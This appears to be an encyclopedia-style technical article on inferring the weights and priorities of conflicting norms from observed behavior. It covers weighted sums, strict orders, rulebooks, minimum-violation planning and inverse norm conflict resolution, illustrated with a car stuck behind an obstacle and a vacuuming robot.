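# Inferring the weights and priorities of conflicting norms from observed behavior

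## Norms, conflicts between them, and three ways to rank them

Inferring norm priorities from behavior means using what people do or choose to work out which of their rules matter most to them when they cannot follow every rule. The subject draws on robotics, formal logic and the psychology of norms. Much of the work concerns self-driving cars and household robots, whose designers have to decide what a machine should do when safety, traffic law and convenience conflict.

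Behavior that complies with every norm carries almost no information about how a person ranks them. The ranking shows only when norms conflict and the person has to give one up. If a driver always stays in her lane, leaves pedestrians plenty of room and arrives on time, someone who watches her for a year could list her norms but still not know which one she would give up first. Even listing the norms is hard from observation alone. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019), in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, note that when people comply with a prohibition, there is typically no behavior to observe.

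### A car behind an obstacle

In the running example, a car is stuck behind an obstacle on a narrow road, with a solid line on one side and a pedestrian on the other. The driver holds three norms: P (keep clear of the pedestrian), L (do not cross the line) and D (do not delay). She has three options, and the numbers measure how badly each one breaks each norm.

| Option | P (clearance) | L (line) | D (delay) |
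|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Cross the line | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Squeeze past | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every row contains a violation, so whatever she does, she breaks something.

Engineers often face this situation. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) opens with a broken-down vehicle that a car can pass only by leaving its lane. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case, with a stationary vehicle in the way, run on the research platform of the self-driving car company nuTonomy. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave room. Swapping only those two rules made the car stay in its lane and pass too close to the vehicle.

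### Norms, trajectories and violation scores

Malle and colleagues define a social norm as an instruction to perform or not perform an action in some context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do too. Standing in line for coffee is a norm by this definition, but putting milk in the coffee is only a common habit, because nobody demands it of others. Formal work mostly leaves out the community and defines a norm as a rule about behavior over time, written as a temporal-logic formula that a course of behavior satisfies or violates. The driving literature usually calls such a norm a "rule".

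Linear temporal logic (LTL) extends ordinary true/false logic with operators for time: G ("at every step from now on"), F ("at some step"), X ("at the next step") and U ("until"). Norm L becomes G ¬overLine, meaning "at every time step, the car is not over the line". In *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) combine G and U to express a simulated vacuuming robot's norm against interrupting people, which says that at all times, the robot keeps quiet until the person has stopped talking.

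Signal temporal logic (STL) does the same for real-valued quantities and real time bounds. If d is the distance to the pedestrian in meters, norm P could be G[0,10] (d ≥ 1.5), which means that at every moment of the next ten seconds, the car is at least 1.5 meters from the pedestrian. STL also assigns each course of behavior a number called its robustness. *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* (Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard rules for computing it. The basic condition d ≥ 1.5 scores d − 1.5, "always" takes the smallest score over the interval, and "eventually" takes the largest. A car whose closest distance is 2 meters gets +0.5, and one that passes at half a meter gets −1. If the robustness is positive, the behavior satisfies the formula, and if it is negative, the behavior violates it.

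The "course of behavior" here is a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. Much of the LTL work models trajectories with a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible states of the world, the actions available in each, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave out the usual reward function and label each state with the basic facts true in it, so that a formula is either true or false of any given trajectory.

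A violation score is a non-negative number for how badly a trajectory breaks one norm, with zero for no violation. In STL, the score is the robustness with its sign flipped if the robustness is negative, and zero otherwise. This gives squeezing past its score of 1 under P. LTL has no built-in degrees of violation, so the score needs a separate definition. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017) count the fewest time steps that must be deleted from a trajectory for the rest to satisfy the formula, with later steps discounted. Ignoring the discount, three steps over the line score 3 under L, and six steps of waiting score 6 under D if D forbids standing still. They rejected a 0-or-1 score because, under "always p", it cannot distinguish a trajectory where p almost always holds from one where it never does.

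Choosing how to score a violation involves judging what makes it bad. For a speed limit of 45 km/h, Censi and colleagues consider three scores. The first is 1 for any speeding, the second is the time spent above the limit, and the third is that time multiplied by the top excess speed. A driver who briefly goes very fast and one who goes slightly too fast all day get the same score on the first. The all-day driver scores worse on the second, but the brief speeder may score worse on the third.

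A norm conflict is a situation in which no available course of action satisfies every norm. For uncertain outcomes, *Learning and obeying conflicting norms in stochastic domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) defines a conflict as any situation where the probability of obeying all the norms at once is zero. Under this definition, the driver would not be in conflict if there were a one-in-a-hundred chance that the obstacle would roll away by itself before the car lost any time, though she would face much the same decision. This problem doesn't arise in the running example because the outcomes are certain.

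In standard deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, two obligations that cannot both be met imply that everything is obligatory. This is called normative explosion. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid it by looking for the best the agent can do given its norms, which requires a way to rank those norms.

### Weights

The most common ranking gives each norm a positive weight and adds up the weighted violations. Writing P(τ) for the score of trajectory τ under norm P, and likewise for the others:

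cost(τ) = w(P)·P(τ) + w(L)·L(τ) + w(D)·D(τ)

The best trajectory is the cheapest. In the example, squeezing past costs w(P), crossing costs 3·w(L) and waiting costs 6·w(D).

In a weighted ordering, many small violations can outweigh a large one. Kasenberg and Scheutz gave their vacuuming robot a weight of 1 for keeping the rooms clean, 5 for not interrupting people, 200 for avoiding damage to itself and 40,000 for not injuring humans. Without discounting, suspending the injury norm for one time step counts as much as suspending the damage norm for two hundred. A weighted ordering always implies such a ratio, whether or not anyone would endorse it.

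A weight is also a penalty per unit of violation, so it means nothing without the units. If clearance is measured in centimeters instead of meters, w(P) has to be a hundred times smaller to leave behavior unchanged. Halder and colleagues list this among the practical objections to weights, which often need normalizing, depend heavily on the scenario and are easy to misread.

### A strict order

A lexicographic ordering ranks trajectories the way a dictionary orders words. Of two trajectories, the one with the lower score on the top norm ranks first, however small the gap. The second norm counts only if they tie on the first, and the third only if they also tie on the second.

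Suppose the order is P, then L, then D. The driver first rules out squeezing past, because it is the only option that violates P. She then rules out crossing, because it does worse than waiting on L, so she waits. Now suppose the norms have weights in the same order of importance, say 4 for P, 2 for L and 1 for D. Squeezing past has a total penalty of 4 and the other two options have 6 each, so she squeezes past. Both rankings treat P as the most important norm, but only the weighted one leads her to crowd the pedestrian.

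The disagreement comes from the sizes of the violations. If every score were 0 or 1, the weights 4, 2 and 1 would reproduce the strict order exactly, since 4 is more than 2 and 1 together. Heavier weights can also make the two drivers agree here. With weights of 10, 3 and 1, the weighted totals are 6 for waiting, 9 for crossing the line and 10 for squeezing past, so the weighted driver waits. But if the delay doubles to 12, the weighted driver crosses the line, while the lexicographic driver would wait through a delay of any length. Halder and colleagues state that a lexicographic order may have no equivalent set of weights, though one can be constructed under special assumptions such as linearity or yes/no objectives.

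The obvious objection to strict orders is that they can make a driver wait forever to avoid a moment over the line. One repair is to add a tolerance. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives each rule a threshold and treats all values at or below it as equally acceptable, which leaves lower-priority rules to decide. If a shortfall of 1 in clearance is allowed, squeezing past no longer violates any rule, so it beats both alternatives even with P at the top. An observer who did not know about the tolerance could easily conclude that the driver puts pedestrians last.

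### A partial order

Both rankings so far require the driver to have a position on every pair of norms, which people may not have. Censi and colleagues proposed the rulebook, a set of rules with a preorder of priority. In a preorder, one rule may outrank another, the two may have equal rank, or they may be incomparable, with no ranking between them. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives an example of each: avoiding collisions outranks using turn signals correctly, staying in the drivable area ranks equally with respecting lane direction, and the safety of property is incomparable with the safety of animals.

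A rulebook ranks trajectory x at least as high as y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less. Suppose P ranks above L and D, and L and D are incomparable. Waiting then beats squeezing past because it scores worse on D but better on P, which ranks higher. Crossing also beats squeezing past because of its better score on P. The rulebook does not rank waiting against crossing. Censi and colleagues regard such gaps as a virtue because they leave the engineer free where nobody has settled the question.

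Making L and D equal instead of incomparable still ranks neither crossing nor waiting above the other at first. Unlike incomparable rules, however, equal rules may be merged into one by a weighted sum, such as L + c·D for any positive c. Crossing then scores 3 and waiting 6c, so the driver waits if c is below one half and crosses if it is above. Weights and strict orders thus become special cases. Wongpiromsarn identifies weighted approaches with rules of equal rank and lexicographic ones with a total order of priority.

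Wongpiromsarn notes in the newer paper that any rulebook can be refined into a total order that contradicts none of its preferences, and that the best choice under the refined order is also a best choice under the original. So if a driver waits, we cannot infer from that single choice whether the driver ranks L above D or does not rank them and picked one of two permissible options.

### Demonstrations and pairwise judgments

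Evidence about how someone ranks norms comes mainly from demonstrations and pairwise judgments. A demonstration is a trajectory that a person, the demonstrator, carried out. A pairwise judgment is an annotator's answer to which of two trajectories is better. People can also rank longer lists of trajectories, but *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) splits each ranking into pairs, so ten ranked trajectories become 45 judgments.

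A demonstration is an implicit comparison with everything the person could have done instead. If the driver waits, and the observer assumes she picked what was best by her own standards, then she judged waiting to be at least as good as crossing or squeezing past. This conclusion depends on the observer knowing what her options were, and she may not have noticed that there was room to squeeze past.

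In a pairwise judgment, the alternatives are explicit and the researcher can choose them. Under a strict order, a driver who waits shows that D ranks lowest, but not whether P outranks L. The researcher can find that out by asking her to compare crossing with squeezing past, two things she would never do while she could wait.

In *The Reasonable Crowd*, Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021) collected judgments of simulated driving and compared this kind of data with demonstrations. Demonstrations are more realistic, but they are hard to obtain for rare or dangerous situations, where norms often conflict. Simulated pairs can cover those situations, but annotators struggle to judge speed and comfort from a video. The two kinds of data may also measure different things. Karagulle and colleagues cite survey evidence that drivers tend to want an autonomous car to drive differently from how they drive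 themselves.

### The inverse problem

Planning derives behavior from a ranking of norms, while the inverse problem is to infer the ranking from observed behavior. Given a list of norms, a violation score for each, a description of the available options, and some demonstrations or judgments, the observer looks for a ranking under which the observed choices are the best available, or as close to best as possible. In *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, Kasenberg and Scheutz pose the problem as computing numerical weights for the relative importance of a set of LTL norms from behavior in an uncertain environment. For pairwise data, Karagulle and colleagues look for weights that give the preferred trajectory in every pair a higher score than the rejected one.

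In the running example, if the driver waits, then 6·w(D) ≤ w(P) and 6·w(D) ≤ 3·w(L). So clearance weighs at least six times as much per unit as delay, and the line at least twice as much. Many sets of weights meet both conditions, and multiplying all three weights by the same positive number never changes a choice, so at most their ratios can be learned. Real systems have far more rules to rank. Censi and colleagues reported about 15 rules in nuTonomy's production code, which allows some 1.3 trillion strict orders, and estimated that full coverage of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200 rules. A single order also may not suit every road. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, treats its priorities as a baseline to be rearranged for different driving contexts.

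Learning the norms themselves is a separate problem, in which the formulas are unknown. Kasenberg and Scheutz search for short LTL formulas that the observed behavior satisfies better than random behavior would. Kasenberg uses one algorithm to find norms and another to weight them, and leaves combining the two to future work. He also explains that finding the norms is not enough, because a learner still needs a way to choose between them when they conflict, and the behavior it learned from may itself have been a compromise between conflicting norms.

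One good reason to hold the list of norms fixed while learning their ranking is that a norm that loses a conflict looks much like a norm that was never there. A driver who waits might rank avoiding delay last, or might not care about delay at all. This confusion also appears in experiments. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), a simulated learner watched three experienced agents and learned most of their norms within 300 steps, but it often mistook a norm that was merely hard to satisfy for one that did not exist. It also tended to infer norms that nobody held.

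Fixing the list of norms removes that ambiguity but introduces another. If the driver waited because she couldn't see whether there was oncoming traffic, and the list has no norm about oncoming traffic, the algorithm can only attribute her caution to a higher weight on the norm against crossing the line.

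## How a ranking produces behavior: minimum-violation planning

To infer a ranking from behavior, an observer needs a model that predicts what a person with a given ranking would do. The usual model is minimum-violation planning, in which the person chooses the behavior whose violations are least bad under the ranking. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) attaches a penalty to each broken rule and defines the goal as minimizing the penalties.

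Suppose the driver behind the obstacle has weights of 10 for P (clearance), 2 for L (the line) and 1.5 for D (delay). The weighted violation is 6 × 1.5 = 9 for waiting, 3 × 2 = 6 for crossing the line and 1 × 10 = 10 for squeezing past, so she crosses. She does this even though she gives a unit of line violation more weight than a unit of delay, because waiting would bring six units of delay and crossing brings only three units of line violation.

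The example is easy because the three options are already listed and scored. A real planner has to find the best plan for a car or robot that can choose a new action at every moment, and the same action can have different results.

### Weighted norms in an uncertain world

Kasenberg and Scheutz built their planner on an older method that finds the behavior most likely to satisfy an LTL formula. If the formula combines all of an agent's norms and those norms conflict, every behavior has zero probability of satisfying it, so the method scores minor and serious violations the same. To fix this, they let the agent suspend a norm for a time step in exchange for a penalty.

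The payment comes from their violation score, the fewest time steps to delete, this time with the discount included. Let γ be a discount factor slightly below 1. Deleting step t costs γ^t, and the violation cost of a trajectory is the cheapest set of deletions that works:

Viol(τ, φ) = min over J of Σ γ^t for t in J, where τ without the steps in J satisfies φ

With γ = 0.99, a car that spends the first three steps over the line scores 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 = 2.9701 instead of 3. The planner searches for the behavior with the lowest expected weighted total.

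Trying every set of deletions would take far too long, so the planner turns each norm into an automaton, a finite-state machine that reads a trajectory one step at a time. For "never over the line", two states are enough: "no violation so far" and "violated". Once the automaton enters "violated", it stays there. The planner then lets the agent keep or suspend each norm at each step. If the agent keeps the norm, the automaton reads the step as usual. If the agent suspends it, the automaton skips the step and its state doesn't change, but the agent incurs a penalty equal to the norm's weight, discounted by γ^t. A driver who is over the line for three steps can suspend L three times, incur a total penalty a little under 3·w(L), and leave the automaton in "no violation so far".

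The agent's best next action may depend on its history. If a norm requires drivers to signal before crossing the line, the state of that norm's automaton shows whether the driver has signaled, which the car's position does not. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore build a product MDP, in which each state combines a state of the world with the current state of every automaton. Kasenberg explains that the best achievable cost in the product MDP depends only on the current state, whereas in the original MDP it depends on history.

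That makes the problem suitable for value iteration, a standard method for MDPs. The planner starts with a provisional cost V(s) for every product state s and repeatedly replaces it with

V(s) = min over actions a of [ cost of the norms suspended by a + γ · expected V(next state) ]

When the values stop changing, V(s) is the lowest expected cost from s onward, and the best action is the one that achieves the minimum.

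Some norms concern the indefinite future, such as "always return to the dock eventually", so the agent must both keep its accumulated penalty low and end up among states where it can go on satisfying every automaton forever. The planner identifies those groups of states first. Any state that cannot reach one keeps its starting value, which is the highest total penalty possible, so the agent avoids it. After each new event, the agent also reconsiders its past decisions to keep or suspend norms, because an unlucky outcome can change which suspensions had the lowest penalty.

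### What the vacuuming robot did

Kasenberg and Scheutz tried the planner on their vacuuming robot, whose norms had weights of 1 for cleaning, 5 for not interrupting, 200 for its own safety and 40,000 for human safety. In the simplest scenario, the robot had only the cleaning norm. It could not satisfy the norm completely, because a person kept making messes and the battery kept running down. The robot vacuumed for as long as it could and then recharged, suspending the norm briefly to avoid suspending it permanently. The other scenarios involved conflicts between norms.

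| Scenario | What the robot did | Cost | Alternative | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puddle that would damage the robot | Waited for it to evaporate | 2.97 | Vacuum at once | 200 |
| Broken glass | Vacuumed it | 200 | Ignore it for one step | at least 5,001 |
| Broken glass, person on the phone | Interrupted to warn the person, then left the glass | 103.96 | Vacuum it | 200 |

The 5,001 is 1 for a dirty room plus 40,000 times the 0.125 probability that the person walks in during that step. In the phone scenario, the robot needs one step to reach the person, and there is a 0.8 probability that the person is still talking by then, so the interruption adds 5 × 0.99 × 0.8 = 3.96. The other 100 comes from leaving the floor dirty forever.

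Kasenberg reports that the results matched the researchers' intuitions about the right behavior. The researchers also chose the weights, so the match is evidence that the planner turns weights into sensible behavior, but it doesn't show whether any person has those weights.

The last scenario also depends heavily on the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, the penalty for a floor that stays dirty forever is 1 + 0.99 + 0.9801 + …, which adds up to 100. With γ = 0.995 the same sum is 200, so the total penalty for warning the person and leaving the glass would be about 204, and the robot would damage itself by vacuuming instead. An observer who knows the other weights but wrongly assumes that γ is 0.995 would see the robot leave the glass and conclude that avoiding damage weighs at least 204, when the true weight is 200.

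Discounting also makes the agent short-sighted. At γ = 0.99, an injury to a human that is certain to happen about 530 steps from now counts for less than damage to the robot today. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that discounting the wrongness of future violations is debatable, but the alternatives they consider also have problems. Planning over a fixed number of steps is short-sighted too, and minimizing the average violation per step over an infinite future gives temporary violations no weight.

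Another limitation is that time and memory grow exponentially with the number of norms. If every automaton has two states, ten norms multiply the number of world states by 1,024, and the choices to keep or suspend each norm multiply the number of actions by 1,024 as well. With 15 rules, roughly the number in nuTonomy's production code, each factor would be 32,768. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest using heuristics to pick out the norms likely to matter in a given situation. Their inverse algorithm has the same problem because it compares observed behavior with this planner's output.

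### Planning with ranked rules

Motion planners had already used penalties for skipping time steps, in predictable environments and with a strict order of importance among the rules. *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) used discrete models of robots. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) extended the approach to a car that moves continuously and cannot turn on the spot.

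In this version, the car must reach its destination. Among the paths that get there, the planner picks those with the least violation, and then the fastest of those. Because the car must arrive, the strict order cannot leave it waiting forever.

The rules come in ranked classes. Staying off the sidewalk is at the top, followed by not crossing a solid center line. The lowest class contains two rules, against driving in the wrong direction and against crossing a dotted line. The planner adds up weighted violations within each class, so each path gets three scores. It compares paths on the highest class first and uses a lower class only to break ties, so no reduction in lower-class violations can outweigh driving on the sidewalk. In one simulation, two obstacles blocked the car's lane. Pulling back into the lane between them scored 87.4 in the lowest class, because of the extra line crossings,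 and staying in the oncoming lane past both scored 84.1, so the car stayed in the oncoming lane. When the researchers left out the dotted-line rule, the car pulled back in between the obstacles.

The search works much like an ordinary search for the shortest path. Suppose two partial paths have brought the car to the same position, with the automata in the same states, and their scores so far are (0, 1, 5) and (0, 2, 0). Any continuation adds the same amounts to both scores, so the path with two solid-line crossings will always rank worse, and the planner can drop it. Reyes Castro and colleagues sample positions at random, connect them with drivable curves and keep the best path found to each one. They prove that the result converges to the best possible path as the number of samples grows. They also ran the planner on a golf cart at the National University of Singapore, and the cart overtook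 a stalled car by moving into the oncoming lane.

The later paper *Minimum-Violation Planning for Autonomous Systems* (2020) also gives each rule both a weight and a priority, and it restricts the rules to a class of temporal-logic formulas that makes the sampling search more efficient. In *Minimum-Violation Velocity Planning with Temporal Logic Constraints*, Halder and Althoff (2022) applied the principle to the speed of an autonomous shuttle, which breaks its most important constraints only as a last resort.

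For the driver behind the obstacle, two strict orders give these lists of scores.

| Option | Order P, L, D | Order P, D, L |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | (0, 0, 6) | (0, 6, 0) |
| Cross the line | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 3) |
| Squeeze past | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) |

She waits under the order P, L, D and crosses under P, D, L. A driver with weights of 10, 2 and 1.5 on P, L and D also crosses, even though her weights put L above D, so an observer who sees only this choice cannot tell her from someone with the strict order P, D, L. If the delay were only 3, the weighted driver would wait, because her weighted violation would be 4.5 for waiting and still 6 for crossing. The strict driver would still cross, because she crosses to avoid any delay.

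### When weights can reproduce a strict order

If each norm is simply kept or broken, weights can reproduce a strict order over any number of norms, just as 4, 2 and 1 did for three. Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues (2013), in *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications*, used a planner of this yes/no kind. It earns a fixed reward for each LTL formula that the robot's behavior satisfies and maximizes the sum. To make such a planner follow a strict order, give the lowest norm a weight of 1 and double the weight at each step up. For a norm k places above the lowest, with weight 2^k, the weights underneath add up to

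1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1 < 2^k

so breaking every lower norm still costs less than breaking one higher norm. Another way to see this is to write a 1 for each broken norm and a 0 for each kept one, with the most important norm on the left. The total cost is then that string read as a binary number, and comparing two binary numbers of the same length means comparing their digits from the left, which is exactly what a strict order does. At least one driving benchmark from 2026 uses this encoding.

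Powers of two are the smallest whole-number weights that work, but any set will do if each weight is larger than the sum of all those below it. Exact weights can therefore never be inferred from yes/no choices that fit a strict order. For the 200 rules that Censi and colleagues estimated a city might need, the top weight would be 2^199, and ordinary computer arithmetic would round away violations of the lowest-ranked rules.

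Graded violations cause a deeper problem, because no finite set of weights reproduces the strict order in every situation if scores can take any value. In the running example, every score is a whole number no larger than 6, so powers of seven can reproduce the order P, L, D. With weights of 49, 7 and 1, the weighted totals are 6 for waiting, 21 for crossing and 49 for squeezing past, so the driver waits. As with the weights 10, 3 and 1, a longer delay would change her choice, and so would a small enough violation of the top norm. If squeezing past reduced the clearance by only a tenth of a unit, its total would be 4.9, less than the total for waiting, and she would squeeze past the pedestrian. Larger weights would only move the point at which this happens.

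### Rulebooks and uncertain outcomes

A rulebook can leave some pairs of rules unranked, so the planner may have several best trajectories. Censi and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has four ways to deal with an obstacle.

| Trajectory | Blocked by the obstacle | Leaves its lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | shortest |
| b | 0 | 0 | 1 | longer |
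| c | 0 | 1 | 0 | longer still |
| d | 0 | 1 | 0 | longest |

The rule against being blocked ranks highest and path length ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, with no ranking between them. To check whether b is at least as good as a, the planner looks for rules that b violates more. The only one is length, and b does better on blockage, which ranks higher, so b beats a. By the same test, c and d also beat a, and c beats d because it is shorter. Neither b nor c beats the other, because b violates clearance, c violates lane keeping, and they do equally well on blockage, the only rule ranked above those two.

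Censi and colleagues prove that these comparisons never form a cycle, and that two trajectories are equally good only if they score the same on every rule. At nuTonomy, developers added priorities until they had a total order, which a minimum-violation planner could follow. In this example, their ranking of lane keeping against clearance would decide between b and c. Someone who inferred priorities from the car's driving would therefore recover the developers' decisions along with any priorities a regulator had set.

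The original rulebook compares outcomes after the fact, when everyone knows what the pedestrian did. Wongpiromsarn extended it in 2026 to choices made in advance. In a risk-aware rulebook, each rule has a tolerance threshold and a risk measure, which turns the range of possible violations into one number. The score is

r_risk(τ) = max{ risk of violating r on τ − threshold, 0 }

and the planner compares these scores in the same way as before.

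Her example has a car traveling at 15 meters per second toward pedestrians on a sidewalk. If the car keeps its speed, the probability that someone steps into the road is 0.001. If it slows down gently, the probability rises to 0.01, because some pedestrians think the car is letting them cross, but a collision would be less severe, with a squared impact speed of 175 instead of 225. Slowing down is therefore worse on average, with an expected violation of 1.75 against 0.225, but better in the worst case. The car can also avoid a collision entirely by braking hard enough to stop or by moving a meter out of its lane.

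The rulebook puts avoiding collisions first and lane keeping second, above traffic flow and comfort. If the car accepts a collision probability of 0.001, it keeps its speed, because that breaks none of the other rules. If it accepts only a lower probability, it brakes hard or moves over, depending on how much lane deviation it tolerates. With certain worst-case thresholds, gentle braking is the best choice. The order of the rules is the same in every case, so an observer can mistake a driver's attitude to risk for her priorities. Planning with these rulebooks is also harder, because existing algorithms still work only when the risk measure is the expected value and violations add up along the trajectory.

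### Adding noise

All the models so far predict that a person always picks a best option. If an observer took this literally, a single slip would rule out the person's true weights forever. Inference methods therefore often use a noisy-choice rule, also called the softmax or Boltzmann rule, in which the probability of an option is proportional to the exponential of minus its cost:

probability of τ = exp(−cost(τ)) / Σ exp(−cost(τ′)), summed over all options τ′

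With the weights 10, 2 and 1.5, the costs are 9 for waiting, 6 for crossing and 10 for squeezing past. The driver crosses about 94% of the time, waits about 5% and squeezes past a little under 2%. If she waits once, that is now weak evidence against these weights instead of a contradiction.

Under this rule, the overall size of the weights matters as well as their ratios. Doubling all three weights raises the probability of crossing to 99.7%, and halving them lowers it to 74%. Many versions of the rule also multiply the cost by a consistency parameter, but choices alone cannot separate this parameter from the size of the weights, because a driver who cares twice as much about everything behaves the same as one who chooses with half as much noise.

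The rule is also sensitive to how the observer lists the options. If two ways to cross the line are equally good and the observer counts them separately, the total probability of crossing rises to about 97%, even though the driver has not changed. This is a serious problem for continuous driving, where any maneuver has countless slight variations.

A strict order doesn't provide the numerical costs the formula needs. For yes/no violations, one way to supply them is the power-of-two encoding. Under the order P, L, D, it gives costs of 1 for waiting, 2 for crossing and 4 for squeezing past. The formula then predicts that the driver waits 71% of the time, crosses 26% and squeezes past 4%. These percentages depend partly on the encoding, since powers of three would reproduce the same strict order but predict fewer mistakes.

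### What the model assumes about the demonstrator

Minimum-violation planning assumes that the demonstrator looks far enough ahead to foresee violations. The car in Huang, Mair and colleagues' *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) plans only two seconds ahead, so it often cannot avoid a violation that would occur at 2.1 seconds. In one scenario, the car is overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. Every short plan complies with the rules until the car is too close to the sign to get back into the right lane. An observer who assumed perfect foresight would conclude that the driver gives the sign a low priority, although the rulebook ranks it second of three rules, after a safe following distance. A version that learned to predict violations began treating the left lane as risky about 70 meters before the sign, compared with 50 meters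 for the version without learning.

The demonstrator also has to know what her options are and how likely each outcome is. Kasenberg and Scheutz assume that the agent knows every transition probability in the MDP, though they concede that this is rarely true in practice. Even an agent with perfect information may not find the best option in time. In one simulation by Reyes Castro and colleagues, the planner's early path crossed a solid line twice, and after more computation it found a path that crossed only once. If a car followed the early path, the rule against crossing solid lines would seem to have a lower priority than it does in the car's ranking.

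Finally, the model assumes that the demonstrator has no motive outside the listed norms. Under the noisy-choice rule, the observer can treat a single unexplained wait as a slip. But if the driver with weights of 10, 2 and 1.5 waits every time because she likes to finish her phone calls, the observer will infer that the line's weight is at least twice delay's, when it is really 4/3 times delay's.

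## Recovering norm weights from demonstrations: inverse norm conflict resolution

In 2018, Kasenberg and Scheutz published an algorithm that runs their planner backwards. They call it inverse norm conflict resolution (INCR).

### The algorithm

INCR takes observed trajectories, an MDP of the demonstrator's environment, and a list of LTL norms, and returns one weight for each norm. As Kasenberg describes it, the algorithm searches for weights that bring the planner's optimal policy as close as possible to the observed policy. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

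To estimate the observed policy, the observer runs the trajectories through the norms' automata to map each time step to a state of the product MDP. The observer then counts how often the demonstrator took each action in each state. If a driver reached the obstacle 1,000 times with the automata in the same states and crossed the line 936 times, the observed probability of crossing there is 93.6%.

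Kasenberg measures the distance between the two policies by relative entropy, or KL divergence, which is a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts choices that really follow another. With the observed policy first, the relative entropy in a single state is

Σ π_obs(a) · ln( π_obs(a) / π_w(a) ), summed over all actions a

where π_w is the policy that goes with the weights w. It is zero if the policies match, and minimizing it amounts to picking the weights that make the observed choices most probable. Swapping the two policies gives a different number, which mainly penalizes the weights for predicting actions that the demonstrator never takes.

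The algorithm reduces this number by gradient descent, changing each weight a little in whichever direction improves the fit. That cannot work with a strictly optimal policy. At weights of 10 for clearance (P), 2 for the line (L) and 1.5 for delay (D), the best option is to cross. If w(L) rises, the prediction stays the same until w(L) passes 3, when it jumps to waiting. Between jumps the gradient is zero, so it doesn't show which way to change the weights. A single unexpected wait would also make the relative entropy infinite. Replacing the strict policy with the noisy-choice rule solves both problems, because every change in a weight then shifts the probabilities slightly.

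Kasenberg also uses fixed-point iteration, the kind of repeated updating used in value iteration, because the cost of an action now depends on the costs of later actions, and all of them depend on the weights. A natural way to combine the two is to compute the costs for the current weights, compare the resulting policy with the observed one, adjust the weights, and repeat.

### From one crossing to a thousand trips

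Suppose the observer sees the driver cross the line once, and assumes that she chose the best option. Crossing then costs no more than waiting or squeezing past:

3·w(L) ≤ 6·w(D), which means w(L) ≤ 2·w(D)

3·w(L) ≤ w(P)

A unit of line violation therefore weighs at most twice as much as a unit of delay, and at most a third as much as a unit of lost clearance. Gradient descent cannot find definite weights from this single crossing, because the observed policy crosses 100% of the time and the noisy-choice rule approaches 100% only as the weights grow without limit.

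Repeated choices are more informative because the driver's occasional departures from her usual choice reveal how large the cost differences are. Under the noisy-choice rule, the logarithm of the ratio between two options' frequencies equals the difference between their costs. Say that in 1,000 trips she crosses 936 times, waits 47 times and squeezes past 17 times. Then

6·w(D) − 3·w(L) = ln(936/47) ≈ 3

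w(P) − 3·w(L) = ln(936/17) ≈ 4

Weights of 10, 2 and 1.5 would produce these frequencies, and they satisfy both equations. Gradient descent would have to find such a solution from a starting guess. For a single choice like this one, the gradient for each norm is the average observed violation minus the average predicted violation. If the driver breaks a norm more than the current weights predict, that norm's weight goes down. Starting from weights of 1 and taking a step of 0.1 times the gradient gives these results.

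| Norm | Observed violation per trip | Predicted violation per trip | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| P (clearance) | 0.02 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| L (line) | 2.81 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| D (delay) | 0.28 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

The relative entropy falls from about 2.0 to 1.3 in that step. But if the weights have to stay at or above zero, the search ends at 4, 0 and 0.5, not at 10, 2 and 1.5. These weights fit the data perfectly but give no weight to a norm the driver holds. There are two equations for three unknowns, so many sets of weights fit equally well, and the starting guess determines which one the search finds. A different situation can distinguish between these sets. Here is how the driver would choose if the delay were 3 instead of 6.

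| Weights of P, L, D | Delay of 6 | Delay of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 2, 1.5 | Crosses 20 times as often as she waits | Waits 4.5 times as often as she crosses |
| 7, 1, 1 | Crosses 20 times as often as she waits | Does both equally often |
| 4, 0, 0.5 | Crosses 20 times as often as she waits | Crosses 4.5 times as often as she waits |

In this one-choice example, gradient descent always reaches a perfect fit if its steps are small enough. When the agent makes a series of choices, it may not, because changing a weight also changes what the agent would do later, and therefore the penalty for acting now. The search can then stop at a local optimum, where no small adjustment helps even though very different weights would fit better. Starting the search from several guesses reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

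### Norms compared with rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the more common way to learn from demonstrations. It infers a reward function, which assigns a number to each step of behavior, and assumes that the demonstrator was trying to maximize the total reward. In the example of the driver behind the obstacle, if the reward is minus the weighted number of violations, IRL with the noisy-choice rule uses the same formula as INCR and recovers the same weights.

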